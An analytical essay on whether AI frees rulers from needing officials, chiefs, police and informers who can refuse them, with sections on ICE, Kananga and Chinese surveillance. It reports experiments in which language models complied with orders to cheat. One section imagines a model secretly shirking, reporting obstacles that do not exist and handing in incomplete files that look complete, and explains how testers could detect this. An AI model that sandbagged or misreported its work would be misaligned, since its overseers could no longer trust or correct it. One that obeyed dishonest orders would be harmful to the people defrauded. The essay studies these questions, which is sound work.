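A government that handed decisions to AI would want to know how it responds to a bad order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared machines with people. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could gain by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves. When a machine reported for them and they wrote explicit rules for it, about 75 per cent were honest. The share fell to between 12 and 16 per cent when they only had to set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get a false report without asking for one.

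The researchers then gave written instructions to human agents and to language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases and the models in roughly 60 to 95 per cent, depending on the model and the task. Results were similar in a second task, which imitated tax evasion. Telling the models specifically not to cheat in this task reduced their compliance more than general ethical reminders did. Such a prohibition would be little protection against a government, which could leave it out of its instructions.

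The stakes in these experiments were small, the models are now old, and the human agents did not risk their careers by refusing. Officials who could lose a salary and a pension would probably refuse much less than 60 per cent of the time. *PowerBench* used newer models and requests closer to politics, and the least compliant model refused only about a third of them. Because not every shift in power is illegal, its refusal rates don't directly show how a model would respond to an unlawful order.

 

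O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why the difference between people and machines might last. American civil servants have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and a later government may prosecute them if they break it. They also have moral and political commitments. AI systems have none of these incentives by default, and governments will want obedient ones. Such systems won't leak either, because developers will build them to keep government secrets. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up, so officials might choose AI for the work they most want to hide. O'Keefe and his co-authors add that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

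### Building refusal into the machine

Anthropic has tried to train its Claude models to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people who seized power this way have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained the power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still check it, and whether they are acting openly.

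This is close to Greif's argument, with the administrators' leverage moved into software. But Anthropic allows Claude fewer kinds of resistance than human officials have. Claude may decline openly, but it should not deceive the people it works for, sabotage a task or secretly hold back effort, and for now it should practically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. In Brehm and Gates's terms, Anthropic permits refusal and forbids dissent-shirking and sabotage. It has good reason to, because training is imperfect and nobody could safely rely on an AI that secretly chose which orders to carry out well. However, a ruler can easily deal with an open refusal by switching to another model the same day, whereas he may take years to discover which of his officials are shirking.

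Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that a company's document cannot do the job of officials who might refuse orders. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it, and voluntary principles tend to last until they become inconvenient. His example is OpenAI, which called advertising a last resort, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models. Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it, so it may not apply where a soldier's refusal matters most. When Anthropic resisted the Defense Department in early 2026, it relied on the terms of its contract.

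Abiri's deeper objection is about who decides which principles an AI follows. In 2023 Anthropic helped survey about 1,000 Americans on what those principles should be, and their list overlapped with the company's own by only about half. Abiri wants public institutions to write the rules. That would meet his objection about legitimacy, but a government that controlled those institutions could still write obedience into the rules.

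A state can also avoid the issue by choosing a model whose maker cannot control its use. Rozenshtein notes that DOGE used a Meta model that anyone can download and run, so Meta could not have withdrawn it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore look to legislatures and courts, asking whether Congress could buy only systems that obey court orders automatically, answer its subpoenas, or report abuses to its committees. These are research questions, and Rozenshtein says developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. A president could also veto the legislation. But such a requirement would bind every supplier, which one company's constitution cannot do.

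### Can machine officials shirk?

In principle, an AI could also pretend to comply while shirking, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. Suppose a ministry uses a model to prepare deportation cases, and training has left the model with objections to the policy that it doesn't state. It could give up on searches that would have succeeded, report obstacles that don't exist, and hand in incomplete files that look complete.

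If a model secretly held back effort on an order it disagreed with, it would be shirking as a dissenting official might, and an official who read only the finished files might never notice. Anthropic's rule against this implies that the company thinks a model could do it. An open refusal would at least let a ministry defend the order, change it or find another model.

A ruler who replaced his officials with such a model would still face the problem that Brehm and Gates described. He would also make it worse in one respect, because copies of one model share a disposition and might all hold back on the same policy at once.

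Citizens could not rely on a model secretly doing poor work as a safeguard, however. It might not hold back effort on the orders that a court would find illegal, and it could just as well hold back on a lawful policy that voters had chosen. People can also see a civil servant resign or read what she tells a newspaper, and other officials may follow her example. A model's secretly poor work can't win public support or encourage others to resist, because people don't know about it.

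A ruler could also detect shirking more easily in a model than in human officials. He could give the model the same files many times under two descriptions. If it found 90 per cent of the errors when the files were described as tax refunds but only 75 per cent when they were described as deportation cases, he would have good reason to think it was holding back. This would not work with human staff, who would remember the first attempt and guess what he was testing. Correcting the behaviour would be harder than detecting it, because a developer who trained it away without knowing its cause could not be sure whether the model had stopped holding back or had only become harder to catch.

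## Can AI let a central government rule without local intermediaries?

Local intermediaries such as chiefs, mayors and sheriffs, unlike a central government's own officials, do not owe their positions to it. The government often cannot dismiss them, so they can openly refuse its demands. If AI supplied the local knowledge and labour they now provide, a central government could replace indirect rule with direct rule and stop bargaining with them.

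### Why rulers governed through notables

Mann explains indirect rule mainly by logistics. The men and animals that carried an ancient army's food also ate it. He estimates that in the Near East before Alexander the Great, an army without outside supplies could march at most 60 to 75 miles. Alexander and the Romans may have stretched this to nearly 100 miles, and nobody did better until European farms became much more productive in the eighteenth century. To go farther, an army had to campaign in stages or negotiate with local allies for food.

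In large agrarian societies, soldiers could control people's daily lives only in rich areas near their bases and along the main roads. Over a much larger area, a ruler could only threaten to send an expedition against anyone who stopped paying tribute. The threat often worked, but it left local notables to decide how to raise the tribute and from whom. Mann therefore calls all such societies "territorially federal", however absolute the power their rulers claimed.

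He thinks industrial capitalism ended this arrangement by replacing such societies with nation states, each with a single system of control across its whole territory. But the British Empire had railways and the telegraph and still governed much of Africa through chiefs, so slow transport cannot fully explain why governments rule through local intermediaries.

Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* that the choice between the two depends partly on how centralised the weaker territory already is. A conqueror who finds a king with a working administration can give him orders more easily than replace him. If there are only scattered villages, nobody can make the whole territory obey, so the conqueror has to build an administration. Nigeria roughly fits this pattern. The British ruled the north through its emirs, who had courts and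 tax collectors. In the south-east, where most Igbo villages had no chiefs, the British appointed chiefs, but gave up the system after women revolted against it in 1929.

On this theory, AI would make a central administration cheaper to build but would not make an existing local one worse. A government would therefore gain most from AI where local institutions are weak, which is also where local leaders have the least power to lose.

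Existing local leaders may also fight. After the Spanish conquest of Mexico, the Crown let local elites extract taxes and labour from the population in return for keeping it under control. Garfias and Sellars argue that taking this power back was risky, because the elites might rebel and commoners might take advantage of the disorder. They find that a rapid fall in the local population made it easier, since it reduced both the danger of a general revolt and the elites' reasons to resist. The Crown would have faced the same danger of revolt even with perfect information about every village.

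Direct rule removes a layer of people who could say no to the centre, but it is not necessarily more despotic than indirect rule. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani argued in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) that colonial indirect rule turned African chiefs into local despots. A chief could make rules, judge cases, punish offenders, collect taxes and demand unpaid labour, and he answered to a colonial officer, not to the villagers. The colonial state had few officials, but the chief was close enough to punish a villager who offended him. A distant office that applied written rules might have treated the villager better.

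Other scholars view indirect rule more favorably. According to *State Building Lessons from the British Empire* (2020), colonies that the British ruled through indigenous leaders could develop politically more like independent states than directly ruled colonies could. How removing intermediaries affects ordinary people therefore depends a good deal on whether those intermediaries answered to them.

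### Tax collectors in Kananga

Chiefs have knowledge of the local people and authority over them, both of which a central government might want. AI could more plausibly replace the knowledge than the authority. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo that makes it possible to examine the two separately.

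In 2018 the government of Kasaï-Central, a province that had been raising about 30 US cents in tax per person per year, ran a property tax campaign in its capital, Kananga. It randomly assigned the city's 356 neighbourhoods to different kinds of collector. Tax ministry agents went door to door in some neighbourhoods, and local city chiefs did so in an equal number. City chiefs are usually respected, long-standing residents who need the city's approval but often serve for life, without a regular salary. Both kinds of collector had the same training and receipt printers, and earned on average 30 per cent of what they handed in. Most owners owed about $2 a year, and those with better-built houses owed about $9.

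The chiefs raised the share of owners who paid by 3.2 percentage points more than the state agents did, and collected 44 per cent more revenue. The 2020 working paper, which reports gains of 3.3 points and 43 per cent, explains the reasons in detail.

In a third group of neighbourhoods, state agents spent half a day with the chief before they went back to collect. The chief went through the property register line by line and rated each owner's ability to pay and, later in the campaign, willingness to pay. These agents did better than uninformed agents by 2.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the calculation, which is roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the chiefs' advantage. They made no more visits than the others, but they chose better houses to visit.

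Balán and colleagues also looked for signs that owners paid chiefs out of respect or fear. On the first round, when collectors registered properties, they had to call at every house in order. Chiefs could not choose whom to ask, and they collected no more than state agents did. Chiefs did not have a clearly larger advantage in neighbourhoods where residents thought more highly of them, or where the tax letter warned that the chief's superior could punish people who didn't pay. These results suggest that the chiefs' advantage was mostly knowledge. The evidence is not very strong, though, because few people paid on the first round, only some owners received the letters, and a collector needs little authority to ask for $2.

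State agents relied heavily on how good a house looked, whereas chiefs went to people who had cash and thought well of the government, even if they lived in mud-brick houses. A model that analyzed satellite photographs would supply little of the chiefs' knowledge, because it would mostly detect what state agents could already see from the street.

Another result from the study gives the decoupling thesis more support. The researchers used the chiefs' ratings to identify which household characteristics, such as the owner's age and employment, went with a good rating, then predicted whom chiefs would have recommended in neighbourhoods where agents had never consulted one. Owners with good predicted ratings were more likely to pay there too, so a simple statistical model reproduced part of a chief's judgement. But the model was built from ratings that chiefs had given, and its household data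 came from interviews that residents could have refused. There would be few other data to use in Kananga, because only 18 per cent of households there have any electricity.

The informed agents still collected less than the chiefs. Balán and colleagues suggest that some knowledge, such as when a particular family will have money, is hard to pass on in one meeting. Mobile payment records might show this better than any chief. The researchers expect the chiefs' advantage to shrink as the formal economy grows and produces more records, which the government would have to get from firms.

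Better tax lists would leave the chiefs' authority intact. City chiefs also settle property disputes, organise the weekly unpaid labour that keeps neighbourhood roads passable and, according to Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and Tourek, decide who benefits from development programmes. The state agents only had to learn who could pay, but to do these other jobs they would need residents to accept their decisions.

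*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, suggests how outsiders gain that acceptance. The groups relied more on chiefs in villages where the chief was powerful compared with them. Over time, they came to rule directly in place of the chiefs, collecting more taxes and judging disputes themselves, partly because the chiefs had worked to make them seem legitimate. A government that used AI to learn everything a chief knows would still lack the chief's help in gaining acceptance, and it might have given the chief a reason to turn people against it.

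Mamdani's description does not fit Kananga's chiefs very well. They were about 2 percentage points more likely than state agents to take bribes, but they were more likely to exempt elderly and disabled owners, as the law requires, and residents trusted the government no less afterwards. However, they are urban chiefs with much narrower duties than the rural chiefs Mamdani wrote about. The additional payers Kananga's chiefs found all lived in cheaper houses but had about as much income and ready cash as taxpayers elsewhere.

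### Village elections in China

A central government may also create local authority because it needs someone to watch its own officials, and later take that authority away. In *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2022) think the Chinese Communist Party allowed villages to elect their leaders for this reason.

In the 1980s, about 700,000 of China's village governments carried out national policy for around a billion rural people, and the central government was too poor to supervise them. A village chairman appointed by the Party could neglect the roads without much risk. The villagers would notice, so the government let them vote him out. This cost very little, but an elected chairman had less reason to carry out orders that his voters hated.

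Martinez-Bravo and colleagues tested this with records from more than 200 villages over nearly four decades. Provinces introduced elections in different years, and the timing seems to have been unrelated to what the villages were like, so the researchers could compare villages that already had elections with villages that did not yet. After the first election, villages spent more on public goods and leased less land to enterprises. They also gave more exemptions from the One Child Policy and lost less land to expropriation. Elected chairmen gained influence over decisions relative to the village Party secretary, whom the Party still appointed.

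So the chairman had become a real intermediary, as Mann's later account of infrastructural power would predict. He did the government's work more effectively when villagers wanted it done and weakened its effect when they did not.

From the early 2000s, county governments tightened their control over village budgets and sent officials to visit more often. Village chairmen lost autonomy fastest where county revenue grew fastest as a share of the local economy, and those further from the county seat lost less. Distance still protected people, in this case by making inspection harder. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the county's size and wealth and the village's importance to the county budget. They accept that changes in national leadership also mattered, but argue that no leader could have reasserted control without a bureaucracy able to exercise it.

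This is probably the best evidence for the decoupling thesis's claim that rulers withdraw a concession once they no longer need the people who received it. Village elections were an unusually easy concession to withdraw, because the Party had granted them from above and villagers had not organised to win them. The Party also did not have to abolish the elections, which remain in law.

Counties gained control of village officials through money and staff, and AI played little part. The researchers note that information technology has probably made supervision cheaper since then, and AI could extend this by auditing every village account or checking a road from photographs. If so, remote villages should be the next to lose autonomy, a prediction that could be tested. But counties kept the village officials because they still needed people on the spot to mediate quarrels and persuade families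 to give up land. Chinese cities likewise still employ neighbourhood workers alongside their cameras.

### American immigration enforcement

The United States has provided a more direct test since 2025, because the central government has bought AI tools for a task that many local governments refuse to help with. The federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds and deports people who are in the country illegally. Local police and jails meet far more of these people than ICE does, but the Supreme Court has held that the federal government cannot order states to enforce federal law. Some states and many cities forbid or limit cooperation with ICE.

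ICE responded partly by getting better information. In April 2025 the data company Palantir won a contract worth almost $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to pursue and managing deportations (TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*). ICE also uses a Palantir tool called ELITE. According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), ELITE combines information from government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet. It puts possible targets on a map, compiles a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. Officers have used it to look for "target rich" areas as well as individuals.

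The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes ELITE as producing "normalized address data". It says the tool does not meet the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI, so the stricter rules do not apply. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that ICE let new recruits use ELITE before they passed background checks and never published the privacy assessment the law requires.

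Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. Court filings in July 2026 showed that officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had improperly given ICE data about millions of people, which ICE then passed to Palantir (Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). State governments run Medicaid jointly with the federal government and collect much of this information. Several Democratic-led states have sued. Even a state that forbids its police to help ICE must send residents' details to Washington to insure them through Medicaid. The federal government has therefore become less dependent on local police for addresses.

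Officers still have to visit the address and make the arrest, however. Suppose that ELITE's address is right 80 per cent of the time and that the person is at home for half of the visits to correct addresses. A team that makes five visits a day will make two arrests on average (5 × 0.8 × 0.5). If better software raised the accuracy to 95 per cent, the team would make about 2.4. The software improves address information, which is no longer the scarcest resource, and Lindvall and Teorell expect such an improvement to add little to a state's capacity.

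ICE can arrest people more easily in jail than at large. It can send a jail a detainer, a request to hand over a prisoner instead of releasing him. Guards have already searched him, and two officers can collect him. ICE does not need AI to find him either, because for more than a decade the fingerprints that local jails send to the FBI have gone automatically to the immigration authorities. ICE therefore often knows that a jail in an uncooperative city holds someone it wants. If the sheriff ignores the detainer and releases him, ICE has to send a team to look for him.

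Local police also supply routine contact with the public. A state trooper who stops a speeding driver has a legal reason to talk to him and a chance to check his identity, while a federal agent with a list of addresses has neither. Under section 287(g) of the immigration law, ICE can deputise local officers to make immigration arrests during their ordinary work. The federal government ended this version of the programme in 2012, after the Justice Department found that participating sheriffs in Arizona and North Carolina had engaged in racial profiling, and revived it in January 2025.

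*Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026), a study for the advocacy group FWD.us, estimates that ICE has deputised about 29,000 state and local officers, twice as many as in February 2026. ICE itself has about 11,600 deportation officers. Comparing the two numbers overstates the local contribution, because deputised officers spend most of their day on other work. In some states, though, local officers made more than half of the immigration arrests in June and July. Four in five participating agencies police places with fewer than 50,000 people, and small agencies deputise about half their officers on average. In these places, Mamdani's point about local despots applies to anyone the police suspect of being an immigrant.

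Some states and localities help hold people in ICE detention, at some financial risk to themselves, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *When States and Localities Participate in ICE Detention, They Harm Immigrant Families*.

ICE tried relying mainly on its own agents and then partly retreated. In January 2026, federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti during a large operation in Minneapolis, which led to a public outcry. The White House then sent Tom Homan, its "border czar", to offer Minnesota a deal in which ICE would move agents elsewhere if local governments opened their jails to it or deputised their police. *Inside the ‘Shadow Surge’ Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* (Villagran et al., 2026), a Marshall Project analysis, shows that large city operations then became rarer while arrests rose almost everywhere, and that much of the increase depended on local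 police. ICE made nearly 51,000 arrests in August, more than in any earlier month on record.

This suggests that local police supply some of the authority that the Kananga trial could not detect. People protest much less when a highway patrol they know and pay for arrests a local driver than when a column of federal agents enters their city, and an address database cannot give ICE that authority.

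Federal reach has clearly grown, but so has local police help to ICE, so the national totals are not evidence that federal reach depends less on local help. States that refuse to help are a better test. Arrests have risen in nearly all states, and News From The States' *ICE arrests in Minnesota return to pre-surge levels while soaring nationwide* (2026) lists California, which has restricted police help to ICE since 2018, among four states that together accounted for over half of July's arrests. But California also has more immigrants than any other state, and Congress has given the Department of Homeland Security very large sums, so it is hard to say how much ELITE contributed.

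Local governments can still slow ICE down by refusing to let it use their jails. *Cooperation with ICE doesn’t stop community arrests* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2026) found that states that refused detainers had fewer arrests overall. Prison Policy Initiative campaigns against mass deportation, and refusing states differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that refusal caused the whole difference. The paper also found that ICE went on arresting people at home and at work in states that cooperated, contrary to what Homan had offered, so local governments seem to get little in return for opening their jails.

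Money is a clearer sign of how much ICE needs local police. It now offers local agencies $60,000 a year for every officer they deputise, and bonuses for meeting arrest targets, much as Kananga's government paid its chiefs by results. Silveira and Rose estimate that agencies will be eligible for a total of $2 billion or more by the end of the 2026 financial year. The government would not be raising these payments if it were about to do without local police. The law professor Sharma (2026) warns in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch* that automated enforcement avoids the institutions that should hold it to account. That may already be true of how ICE chooses its targets, but to make arrests it still relies on thousands of sheriffs and police chiefs who could end their agreements.

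## Does AI surveillance replace informers and neighbourhood workers?

American immigration officers need the help of sheriffs whom Washington cannot command, whereas China's Communist Party chooses every provincial governor and police chief. No court or parliament can stop the party from jailing a critic, and its government can find and count almost all of the country's 1.4 billion people. China is therefore the main present-day candidate for Mann's authoritarian type, which is strong in both despotic and infrastructural power. It also probably has more surveillance cameras than any other country. If AI can free a state from needing informers and neighbourhood workers, the effect should be visible there.

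### Who does the watching

Until the 1980s most Chinese city-dwellers depended on a danwei, the state work unit that gave them a job, a flat, medical care and a pension, and also monitored them. Market reforms weakened the work units. In *Infrastructural Power and Neighbourhood Governance*, Sun and Yip (2018) describe how Shanghai rebuilt its reach through residents' committees, which dated from the early 1950s. By law residents elect these committees, but in practice the local government funds them and appoints their officials. Besides keeping order, the committees dealt with unemployment and extended welfare, so residents had their own reasons to talk to them. Sun and Yip call the result infrastructural power, in Mann's sense.

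From the 2000s Chinese cities divided their neighbourhoods further, into "grids" of a few hundred households. A worker walks round each grid and reports new tenants, blocked drains and family quarrels to a city platform by phone. In early 2020 the province of Zhejiang had about 330,000 grid workers for nearly 60 million people, or about one for every 180 residents. The Stasi had about the same ratio of full-time staff to East Germans, but grid workers spend much of their time on rubbish, fire safety and pensions.

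The Chinese Communist Party had just over 100 million members at the end of 2024, about one adult in eleven, and more than five million local organisations. Any workplace with three or more Party members is supposed to form a Party cell.

The best-known estimates of the other watchers come from Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College. Most of the figures below are from China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), and his estimate for the domestic security police is from The Diplomat (2024).

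| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Uniformed police | about 2 million |
| Domestic security police | about 100,000 |
| General informers (*xinxiyuan*) | 9.8–15.4 million |
| People on the two main watch lists | 7.3–12.7 million |

The informer figure excludes the specialised informers whom the police recruit for themselves. China would need more than eight million secret police to match the Stasi's density. It manages with far fewer because the Party's political-legal committees, which exist at every level of government, divide surveillance among universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies.

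### Pei's case for labour

Pei (2023) argues in *The Sentinel State* that China's surveillance system depends above all on organised human labour, although many foreign reports credit its success to facial recognition. He pieced together his evidence from the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 counties and districts publish, in which local officials list their accomplishments and sometimes accidentally reveal sensitive numbers.

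Pei thinks technology has too many blind spots to work alone. Cameras mostly record what people do in public, and someone who wants to avoid them can wear a mask or leave his phone at home. An informer in a student dormitory hears what the students say. Somebody also has to visit the people on watch lists, who include repeat petitioners, members of banned sects and former soldiers, to confirm where they are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the yearly session of the national parliament, local authorities may assign five people to watch one person. Pei calls the aim "preventive repression", a term he discussed in an interview with Cheung (2024), meaning that the police try to stop a protest before anybody has organised it.

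He concludes that other dictators can buy Chinese cameras and will see more with them, but won't gain the same control, because "they cannot import the CCP".

Pei's evidence is lopsided, as he partly admits. A county official can boast in a yearbook of having recruited 2,000 informers, but the technical details of the surveillance system are secret, and Pei says outsiders know little about how it works. His method would therefore turn up more evidence of labour than of technology even if both mattered equally. A count of recruits doesn't show how many of them ever report anything useful. According to WBUR (2024), spending on domestic security rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, but it paid for police officers as well as equipment, so the increase doesn't show which mattered more.

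A better test is to compare places that had the technology with places that did not, and two studies have done this.

### Databases and police budgets

Xu Xu studied China's Golden Shield Project, a national police system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. If a petitioner on a watch list bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the police in his home town, who sent officers to stop him. The second phase added street cameras.

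Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from a ruler who doesn't know which citizens are determined opponents. Suppose a county of 500,000 people contains 100 of them. If the authorities can't identify them, they can spend money on schools, clinics and pensions for everybody, so that moderately unhappy people don't join a protest. If a database identifies the 100, the authorities can arrest or harass them instead, which costs less. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would bring more arrests and less public spending.

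Xu could test this because the project reached different places at different times. About 40 prefectures (the level above counties) had finished the first phase by 2005, while some 280 finished later. He compared how spending changed in the two groups, using budgets for about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Counties with the finished system came to spend 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which adjusts for earlier spending, gave 3.6 per cent. Xu treats these as upper and lower limits, and a third method gave 6.9 per cent.

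To study the cameras, he counted political prisoners, using 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database. Counties with cameras each detained about 0.095 more activists a year, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. Across some 660 pilot counties, that comes to roughly 60 more people a year. The number is small because the database contains only cases that human rights groups heard about, and because this kind of repression is selective.

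Welfare spending grew more slowly where the first phase was complete. The shortfall was about 31 million yuan per county, while security spending rose by about 29 million. Farm spending also grew more slowly, but education spending did not clearly change. The combined shortfalls in welfare and farm spending were about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so Xu rules out the explanation that the police used up the money.

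This is some of the best evidence that a government gives people less once it can watch them better, as the decoupling thesis predicts. But it rests on two years of budgets after 2005 and on technology much simpler than today's. Some of the later evidence is also ambiguous. Xu treats smaller grain and cotton harvests in camera counties as a sign that officials had stopped courting the public, but harvests also shrink when a county builds on its fields.

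Xu's results support Pei on labour. His security spending figures exclude the cost of the Golden Shield, most of which the central government paid, and the extra local money went to police, prosecutors and courts. More alerts give officers more people to stop at the station, so better information seems to have increased the demand for human work in this case.

### Cameras after protests

Facial recognition came later and may have different effects. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. They matched these with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news reports recorded between 2014 and 2020.

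Local governments bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), AI purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have driven both, so the researchers also looked only at changes in unrest that the weather helped to cause. The effect was then larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

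To find out whether the purchases worked, they could not simply compare places with more and less AI, since places with unrest buy more of it. They asked instead whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In their basic estimate,

effect of such weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × *A*,

where *A* is the stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. With an average stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.918. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it raises unrest by 0.691, about a quarter less. Where the police had bought many cameras as well, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services.

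The estimate is imprecise. In its basic form it is barely statistically significant at the weakest conventional threshold, though the evidence is firmer when the researchers allow for differences in population. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

One of their secondary results is that police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after buying facial-recognition AI, and a larger share of the recruits went to desks instead of patrols. The software seems to have replaced some patrol work while creating work for analysts. This is the clearest measured sign that AI has replaced watchers in China, but it covers only police recruitment. A force can hire fewer people and still grow, and the finding doesn't show whether residents' committees or informers were doing less.

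### What people stop saying

A camera can identify people without their cooperation, but their opinions are harder to collect because they can keep them to themselves. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression therefore damages the AI that is supposed to assist it. Citizens who fear punishment censor themselves, so the posts a model learns from contain few examples of real dissent. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

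Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). The model became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, since they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly, because they included things that Weibo users would not write.

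A censor who wants to recognise dissent needs somebody, somewhere, to speak freely. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on more liberal ones. This cooperation is unusual because the people supplying it live abroad and don't know they are helping. Chinese people who post on foreign platforms could withhold some of this help. The exiled Hong Kong politician Nathan Law advises them to write plainly there and avoid the puns common inside China, so that censors can't learn from them.

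Yang tested a model that sorted posts by sensitivity, and current language models differ from it in two ways that weaken his argument. They are trained on text in many languages, including a great deal of uncensored Chinese, so developers have already applied the remedy that worked in his test. They can also follow new instructions, so a censor who learns that people are using an innocent phrase to mock the president can describe the phrase to the model in one sentence, without collecting thousands of examples and retraining it.

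Other parts of Yang's argument still hold. Somebody still has to notice the new phrase, and no model can learn an opinion that nobody has expressed. Yang maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't solve the problem. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, adds that political language on Weibo differs from that on foreign platforms, and that in simulations, adding foreign posts did not make up for the bias in domestic ones. The problem Yang describes is therefore probably smaller when the state is reading what people write than when it is trying to learn what they think.

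Censorship can also help a government through the same data. Fortune (2026) reports an audit of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic using 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than in English. A state that fills its own language with friendly text may thus influence foreign AI, even though the same text makes its own censors' models less accurate.

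Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator’s dilemma?* that severe repression hides a dictator's popularity from the opposition as well as from him. This can help him, because people who can't tell how many others share their anger are less likely to risk a protest.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose, even so, that the data were good. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a system looking for dissidents would still produce mostly false alarms, because dissidents are rare. They imagine one that is 99 per cent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a country of 1.4 billion, that means 140,000 threats:

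- the system finds 138,600 of them;
- it also flags 1 per cent of everybody else, which is about 14 million people.

About 99 in every 100 people the surveillance system flags are harmless. If an officer needed one hour to check each person flagged, the work would occupy nearly every uniformed police officer in China for a full day. A higher threshold for flagging people would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

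Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that more powerful AI can't change the arithmetic. With 99.99 per cent accuracy, the system would flag about 140,000 harmless people and 140,000 real threats, and the police could easily check them all. AI might also do much of the checking by reading each person's messages. But no system can reach that accuracy on people who have never written down what they think. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they distinguish finding a known person from finding an unknown one. AI is already good at finding known people, so it suits China's watch lists. Pei thinks these lists could overwhelm the system if an economic slump led another 1 per cent of the population to protest.

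The dilemma also assumes that the state suffers for its mistakes. It has suffered little in Xinjiang, the western region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of six systems that *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. With that many detentions, officials had no need to work out who was harmless. This is an extreme case of the despotic power over minorities that Mann expected of infrastructurally strong states.

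Even the surveillance system in Xinjiang used a great deal of labour. Human Rights Watch took apart the system's phone app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for officers to investigate and gave officers long forms to fill in about each household. The government also sent about a million officials to stay regularly with mostly Muslim families.

### Health codes and the people at the gate

China's campaign to eliminate COVID-19 is the largest test of what software and neighbourhood workers each contribute. From early 2020, phone apps built with help from companies such as Alibaba gave each person a green, yellow or red code. The code depended on factors such as travel, contacts and test results, and could determine whether someone was allowed to board a train, enter a shop or leave home. The system was closer to automatic rule-following than to modern AI, but it decided an enormous number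 of cases without involving an official.

In China's Covid controls, people did most of the work that health-code software did not. In February 2020 the government said that nearly four million community workers were guarding 650,000 urban and rural communities, about six workers for each community and one for every 350 people. They and large numbers of volunteers checked codes and temperatures at gates, organised tests, sealed doors and delivered food. A red code had little effect unless somebody stopped its owner from going out. When Shanghai locked down about 25 million people in spring 2022, many went short of food because local committees could not organise enough deliveries, and some exhausted committee officials publicly resigned.

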